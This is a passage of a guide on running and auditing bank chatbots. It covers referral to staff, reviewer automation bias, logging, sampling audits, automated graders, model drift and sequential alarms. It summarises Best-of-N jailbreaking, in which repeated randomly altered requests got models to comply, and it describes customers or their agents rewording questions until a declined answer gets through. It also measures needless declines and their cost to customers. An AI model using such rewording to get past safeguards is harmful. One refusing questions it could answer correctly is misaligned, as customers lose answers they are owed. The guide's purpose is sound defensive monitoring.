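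A bank should refer a question to staff as soon as the system has a reason to decline it, instead of asking the customer to rephrase, because staff in the Alibaba experiment did worse with customers who were already frustrated. If nobody is free, the chatbot should give an honest estimate of the wait or offer a call back. A referral rate that staff can handle on an ordinary day may be too high on a busy one, as Commonwealth Bank's overtime illustrates.

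### Reviewers who agree too readily

Some banks will show the employee the draft that the chatbot withheld, since editing a draft is quicker than writing a reply. This risks letting errors through, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

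Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion, though it comes from online volunteers rather than bank staff. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, with help from an algorithm. They couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm's predictions were, and didn't rely on it less when it performed badly.

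This can undermine the calculation behind the threshold. In the earlier cost example, the chatbot got 300 of its 1,000 hard questions wrong, while staff answering them unaided got 2% wrong. If staff see the chatbot's drafts and correct only half of the wrong ones, customers get 150 wrong answers instead of 20. At $200 each, the extra 130 errors cost $26,000 a month. Referring all 1,000 questions costs only $8,000 in staff time, so the time saved by showing the drafts can't make up for the cost of the extra errors.

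The simplest remedy is to give the employee the documents and hide the draft until they have written down the key fact, such as the percentage in the contract. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before or while they used AI suggestions reduced their reliance on wrong ones. The participants liked these methods less, so a bank should expect complaints from staff. It could limit the method to questions where an error is expensive and show drafts immediately for the rest.

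A bank can measure how often employees approve wrong drafts by planting some among the referrals, as it can with graders before release, and stopping them before they reach customers. An employee who approves every draft in ten seconds isn't providing the human review that the bank has described to its supervisor, even if the bank's records show that each draft was reviewed.

### Customers who ask again

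A customer whose question is declined can reword it, which is often useful. For example, an assistant may decline "What's the charge if I leave?" because the customer has two mortgages. Rewording it as "What's the charge on my Leeds flat?" supplies the missing detail.

Rewording a question can also get an answer past the threshold without making it more likely to be right, because a confidence score usually shifts a little with the wording. Suppose a chatbot declines questions from 100 customers because it is too uncertain, and each new wording has a 20% chance of scoring just above the threshold. If they all try up to four more times, about 59 of them will get an answer. If 70% of those answers are right, about 18 customers will receive a wrong answer that the threshold was supposed to stop. A bank that counts declines by conversation will also record a lower decline rate, although the chatbot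 is no more capable.

Asking repeatedly also works against legal declines. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent models harmful requests with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. Within 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o complied with 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%. Those models are now old, and no ordinary customer would type a question 10,000 times, but customers are starting to have software that could. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA for clear expectations on records, escalation and disputes where no human is involved, for instance when a customer's own AI agent deals with a firm's chatbot. An agent told to find out the charge may keep rewording the question until it gets a number, without the customer knowing that the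 chatbot declined several times first.

The bank can deal with most of this by making each decline last for the whole conversation. The system should record each declined question and compare later messages with it. If a new message adds a fact or identifies a document, the system can reconsider. If it only changes the wording ("just give me a rough figure"), the system should keep to the earlier decline and offer to connect the user with a person. For legal declines, the system has to recheck the drafted answer for every new wording.

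The same record also protects customers from repeated refusals. Someone who has asked about the same charge three times in three ways clearly wants an answer, and the bank may owe them one. After a second decline on the same subject, the chatbot should refer the question to a person without waiting for the customer to ask.

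## Checking declines and answers after release

If a bank records declined questions so that its chatbot can stick to a decision within a conversation, it can use the same records to check the chatbot over months. A test before release covers one version of the system and questions from one period, and both will change. After release, the bank has to log each question, grade samples of answers and declines, rerun a fixed set of questions, set alarms, and control who may change the threshold.

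### What to log

The bank should store an entry for every question, whether or not the customer got an answer. An entry for the early repayment question might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Question and time | "What would it cost to leave in August?", 3 March, 14:02 | Checking legal deadlines |
| Documents found | Price list of 1 February; no contract | Finding everyone who got an answer from an outdated page |
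| Versions | Dated model name, prompt 37, search index of 2 March | Linking a change in behavior to its cause |
| Confidence and threshold | 0.91 against 0.96 | Confirming that the software applied the rule |
| Draft | "The charge is 3%" | Grading what the chatbot would have said |
| Reason for decline | Uncertainty | Keeping legal and scope declines separate |
| Outcome | Referred at 14:03; staff replied "2%" at 15:20 | Checking that the customer got an answer |

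The outcome is also an easy first check on the draft, as long as the employee replied without seeing the draft. Here the outcome and the draft disagree, so someone should look at the contract.

The list of reasons for declining should include software faults. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes a test program that had to read a decision from each model's output. When it couldn't find one, it recorded a default, such as "investigate", without noting that it had done so. Nobody could later tell the models' decisions from the program's defaults. A chatbot that declines whenever its document search times out could cause the same confusion, and a manager might lower the threshold instead of fixing the search.

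### Auditing the answers

Complaints alone would miss most errors. The chatbot in the cost example answers 7,000 questions a month and gets 70 wrong. If three in ten of the affected customers notice within the month, and one in five of those who notice complains, the bank receives about four complaints. If the number of errors doubles, it receives about eight, which could also happen by chance in a month with the usual number of errors. Complaints are still useful for finding serious cases, and the bank can then use the log to find other customers who got the same answer.

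Customers who receive a needless decline may say even less. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which the same model had refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of 13 precise measurements, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These were risky prompts on general chat services, so the effect may differ in size at a bank. Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress.

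The bank therefore has to grade a random sample of answers. Suppose it grades 400 of the 7,000 answers each month and raises an alarm if it finds nine or more errors. With a true error rate of 1%, the sample contains four errors on average, and the alarm sounds in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, the average is eight, still below the threshold, so the alarm sounds in only about 41% of months. It has about a 79% chance of sounding at least once in three months. Over those three months, customers receive about 210 more wrong answers than they would have at the old rate.

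Larger samples detect the change sooner. The hours below assume two graders spending six minutes each on every answer.

| Answers graded | Hours | Alarm at | False alarms at 1% | Alarms at 2% | At least one alarm in three months at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 9 errors | 2% | 41% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18 errors | 1% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 30 errors | 2% | 96% | Over 99% |

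Increasing monthly checks from 400 to 1,000 costs about $5,800 more a month at $48 an hour. With the additional checks, the bank detects a doubling in the rate of wrong answers about one month sooner on average. This spares customers 70 wrong answers, worth $14,000 at $200 each. If the rate doubles once a year, the bank pays about $69,000 a year to save $14,000.

The bank can usually do better by choosing which answers to grade. Suppose 200 of the 7,000 answers concern repayment charges, and a bad document raises the chatbot's error rate on them from its usual 2% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%, and the random audit of 400 has about a 16% chance of triggering the alarm that month. If the bank instead grades 100 answers about repayment charges and 300 others, with an alarm at six errors in the first group, it is almost certain to catch the problem. But it then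 checks fewer of the other answers, so its chance of detecting a general doubling of their error rate falls to about 23%.

A weighted sample distorts the overall error rate unless the bank corrects for it. Two errors in the 100 and three in the 300 give a raw error rate of 5 in 400, or 1.25%. Weighting each group by its real size gives (200 × 2% + 6,800 × 1%) / 7,000, or about 1.03%.

Targeting improves the precision of that average much less. In a simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), auditing every kind of case at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation. A weighted sample is worth using to catch expensive errors, but a bank shouldn't expect it to reduce the grading needed for a good overall estimate.

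### Auditing the declines

To count needless declines, the bank needs the drafts the chatbot withheld, because a reviewer who sees only the question can't tell whether the chatbot would have answered correctly.

At the threshold of 0.96, the chatbot in the example declines 3,000 questions a month and would have got 87% of them right. If the bank grades a random sample of 200 draft answers to these questions, it should find about 174 right, which puts the true share between roughly 82% and 91%. The bank's cost calculation already includes that many needless declines, so the important check is whether the share changes within a group of questions.

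If a supplier's update raises the chatbot's accuracy on the 2,000 medium questions from 95% to 99% but doesn't raise its confidence scores, the chatbot will keep declining those questions. An audit of answers can't detect the improvement, because the better drafts never reach customers. In a sample of 200 medium drafts, however, the number of wrong ones would fall from about 10 to about 2. Answering the medium questions would now cost $4,000 a month in errors, compared with $16,000 for referring them.

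Sometimes the model itself declines, so there is no draft to grade. The bank can ask again, out of the user's view, and instruct the model to give its best answer. The result only approximates what the model would have answered originally, because the new instruction can change the answer as well as the decision to give one. Moon found that such changes were large enough to affect comparisons between a model's declines and its confidence.

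Legal declines need a different check. A reviewer should ask whether the rule really applied, and ignore whether the draft was accurate.

### Automated graders

A second language model can grade all 7,000 answers for far less money than people can grade 400, but the share of answers it flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose it catches 80% of the 70 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers. It then flags 56 errors and 69 correct answers, which suggests an error rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 1%. People can then check the 125 flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, which contain the 14 errors it missed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a formal version of this method, in which several models judge every item and people check a set proportion of the items, chosen partly from what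 earlier checks found.

Graders have particular trouble deciding whether a reply is a decline. Under the broad definition that Kirichenko and colleagues used, a hedged answer can count as a decline, even though the customer will probably remember the figure in it. If a grader counts 350 hedged answers as declines, the chatbot's measured decline rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. If those answers include 20 of the 70 errors, the measured selective error rate also falls from 1% to about 0.75%.

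Searching for phrases such as "I don't know" causes the opposite problem. Moon compared three graders with human-checked labels on 240 replies. Two language models agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, and a phrase rule 84%. The rule looked only at the first sentence, but in three of the four model families, nearly all declines lacked an opening statement that the model was declining. In Kireyev's study, two automated graders agreed on 89% of the replies they both labelled as refusals or answers, so the choice of grader alone could change a decline rate by several percentage points.

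The bank can avoid most of this by logging what its own software did. If the threshold blocked the draft, the question was declined, and no grader needs to interpret the wording. For the model's own replies, the bank can use separate labels for plain answers, hedged answers and declines. It can also grade every figure that reached a customer, however many caveats surround it.

Automated graders can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a grader. The grader strongly influenced an agent's preferences in eight runs in May, but eight runs of the same test in June showed no influence. The researchers infer from these results that the model was updated without notice, though they can't confirm it. A bank can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred answers that people have graded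 and running them through the automated grader every week. If the grades for these fixed answers change, the grader has changed, even if the chatbot hasn't.

### Rerunning the same questions

Customers' questions vary from month to month, so a change in the decline rate may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Rerunning a fixed set of questions removes that explanation. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, suggests a simple measure:

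drift = questions whose outcome changed / questions rerun

Drift is the share of test questions for which the type of response, such as answering, declining or referring, changes after an update. If a chatbot declines 100 of 500 test questions before an update and a different 100 afterwards, and answers the rest each time, its decline rate is 20% both times, but drift is 40%.

Some drift is chance, so the bank should also run the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which two older OpenAI models gave inconsistent responses to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At those rates, 500 questions would produce 14 to 35 changes without any update. The measure also misses changes that leave the type of answer the same, such as a charge that goes from 3% to 2%, so someone still has to grade the content.

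*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports the most direct test of repeatability in financial work. The test used 480 runs across five models, with questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models gave identical text every time. On the filings questions, a 70-billion-parameter model repeated itself 75% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better.

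That goes too far. Each figure comes from 16 runs, and two replies that state the same charge in different words count as different. The authors acknowledge measuring repeatability, not correctness. They work at IBM, and one of the two models with perfect scores was IBM's. A bank should compare the facts in repeated answers and choose a model mainly by the errors it makes.

A model can also reach the same decision by different steps each time it runs. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented financial cases three times in July 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for that case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path of searches, inputs and results. In one case, two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases, while the third used a slightly different search term and found no history, yet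 all three escalated the case. A bank that compares only final decisions would miss a failed search like this until it changed a decision.

The bank has to update the correct answers to the fixed questions when a fee changes, and add questions about new products. It should also add some fresh questions each month, because a team that keeps tuning the chatbot to the same 500 will eventually make it better at those 500 than at other questions.

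### What makes behavior change

Suppliers can update a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the same model that was in the published safety tests.

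A bank should therefore use a dated version where it can, and rerun its tests even when the name hasn't changed. A dated name may not cover the software around the model, such as content filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same model could decline different questions depending on where the bank buys it. Six of the nine companies also have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, so the bank should check that its contract allows the tests it plans to run.

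Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but it could have been chance, since they ran each prompt only three to five times. Better evidence comes from an incident they cite, in which Anthropic reported that bugs in 2025 had misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. They recommend grouping test questions by risk and blocking an update if any group misses its limit. A bank could block an update if the model fails to decline even one forbidden question in the set, however well it does on the other questions.

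Editing a prompt can change the decline rate as much as switching to a new model. Moon gave small open models the same 75% threshold in three wordings. On average, they declined 20% of questions with the original wording, 35% with one paraphrase and 10% with another. Someone who rewords a chatbot's instructions may therefore change its decline rate without meaning to.

Outdated documents also cause errors. If the bank finds an old price list in the search index, it can search its log for every answer that used the list and write to the customers who received those answers. A similar error occurs when the chatbot answers questions about a new product using an old product's terms. The bank should add the new terms, test questions and a scope rule before the product goes on sale.

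Users also change what they ask after a refusal. In one of the deployments Kireyev studied, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Tricks like those people use to get round safety rules appeared in 17% of those messages, compared with 5% after the model had complied. The users of that service were unusually persistent, and the study doesn't show that they got better at getting round refusals with practice. A bank can count how many of the questions its model declines get an answer later in the same conversation, and grade those answers separately.

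### Alarms that allow daily checking

Grading 20 answers a day is easier to organise than grading 400 at the end of the month, and the team will want to look at the results as they arrive. An ordinary statistical test doesn't correct for repeated checks. Each check carries a set chance of a false alarm, so checking daily makes at least one false alarm much more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated the common practice of repeating an uncorrected test after every new observation. The test raised false alarms on 67% and 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

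Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running score. To test whether the error rate is above 1%, the bank can start the score at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 2, because an error is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

The score works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1. If the true error rate is 1% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. A limit of 50 would keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 2%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule: sound the alarm when the score reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

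If the first 100 graded answers contain six errors, the score is about 25 and the alarm sounds that day. If the error rate jumps to 10%, detection takes about 55 answers on average, or three working days, while a monthly check could leave customers with wrong answers for weeks. The gain is small if the error rate rises only to 2%, because detection then takes about 830 answers, or two months, compared with about two and a half months for the monthly alarm.

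A long period of good results makes this simple version slower to detect a change. After six months at 1%, the score would typically be below 0.001, and a doubling would then take almost seven months to detect. The bank can restart the test each quarter and after every update, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a more complex test that allows for a change at any time, and proposes it as an automatic trigger for undoing an update.

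The simple score assumes random sampling. An auditor who finds two errors about inherited accounts will want to ask more questions about such accounts, but the sample would then no longer be random and the score would be unreliable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers tests that stay valid when auditors choose their next questions based on what they have already found.

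### Who may change the threshold

The bank should let the manager on duty respond to an alarm by raising the threshold, removing a subject from the chatbot's scope or switching the chatbot off, without waiting for a committee. These steps send more questions to staff, so each should expire after perhaps five working days unless someone senior renews it.

Lowering the threshold should take longer. The team that runs the chatbot can propose it, but someone independent should check the graded drafts, and the people who approved the original error cost should approve the change. The record should include the old and new values, the reason, the evidence and the names of those involved. Changes to the prompt, the document search or the model need the same approval, because any of them can change the decline rate even if the threshold stays at 0.96.

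### What an auditor should be able to reproduce

An independent auditor should be able to start from the bank's records and do the following without the help of the team that runs the chatbot:

- recalculate any month's error and decline rates from the individual grades
- draw the same random sample again, using the recorded method
- take any declined question and confirm that the stored score, threshold and rules lead to that decline
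- open the exact version of each document the chatbot used
- identify who approved each change, and what evidence they had

The auditor should also check that the records are complete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted every recorded search from copies of 48 runs. The damaged records still agreed with each other perfectly, because the searches were missing from all of them. Only a comparison with a second record, kept by the software that ran the searches, exposed all 48. At a bank, the auditor can check the chatbot's log against the number of messages on the web server and the number of questions in the staff queue.

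Rerunning the question gives weaker evidence. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a rerun with today's data from one with the original data frozen, and only the frozen one can show how the chatbot behaved at the time. The result also depends on the number of runs. A system that gives one decision 90% of the time and a single alternative otherwise will give matching decisions in 73% of cases over three runs but only 43% over eight. The model may also no longer exist, so the stored entry has to be enough by itself. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon's service listed it only until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

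The main record-keeping rules for American brokers are SEC Rule 17a-4 and FINRA Rule 4511. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep the communications it sends and receives about its business, including internal ones, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Brokers must store electronic records either in a form that can't be altered or with a full history of changes. Rule 4511 applies the same format requirements to the records FINRA requires, and sets a retention period of six years where no other rule gives one.

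A customer's question and the chatbot's reply, including a decline, should therefore go into the archive. A note that passes the question to staff probably belongs there too, as an internal communication. It is less clear whether the broker must archive a draft that it never sent and nobody saw. Archive Intel, which sells archiving services, argues that the suggestion in FINRA's *GenAI* to log prompts and outputs concerns the oversight of AI systems and doesn't create a record-keeping duty. That seems right, but a broker that deletes its withheld drafts loses its only evidence about needless declines, so keeping them as long as the replies is safer.

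Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, and Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of their compliance for two years. The log will contain a lot of personal data, so the bank should limit who can read it and delete entries when the required retention period ends.

### Warning signs

Some problems show up in the pattern of declines before an audit finds enough errors to sound an alarm.

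| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The decline rate is steady but the reasons have changed | A legal filter has failed while the document search has got worse | Rerun the forbidden questions |
| The decline rate is steady but the subjects have changed | A new model declines different questions | Compare outcomes question by question |
| The decline rate falls after an update | The new model guesses more or reports higher confidence | Grade its answers to questions the old version declined |
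| More withheld drafts are right | The model or the documents have improved | Test a lower threshold |
| More declined questions get an answer later in the conversation | Customers are rewording questions until one gets through | Grade those answers separately |
| Hedged replies become more common | An edited prompt encourages caveats | Grade every figure in them |

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports that a small form-filling model trained to copy a larger one can leave different fields blank at the same overall rate, so checking only that rate would miss the change.

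A falling decline rate is the easiest sign to misread, because managers usually want it. Suppose an update cuts the example bank's rate from 30% to 22%, so the chatbot answers 800 more questions a month and saves $6,400 in referrals. If 10% of the new answers are wrong, those 80 errors cost $16,000. The monthly audit of 400 answers would include only about 41 of the new ones and would raise an alarm little more than a third of the time. Grading 100 of the new answers separately would find about ten errors in the first week.
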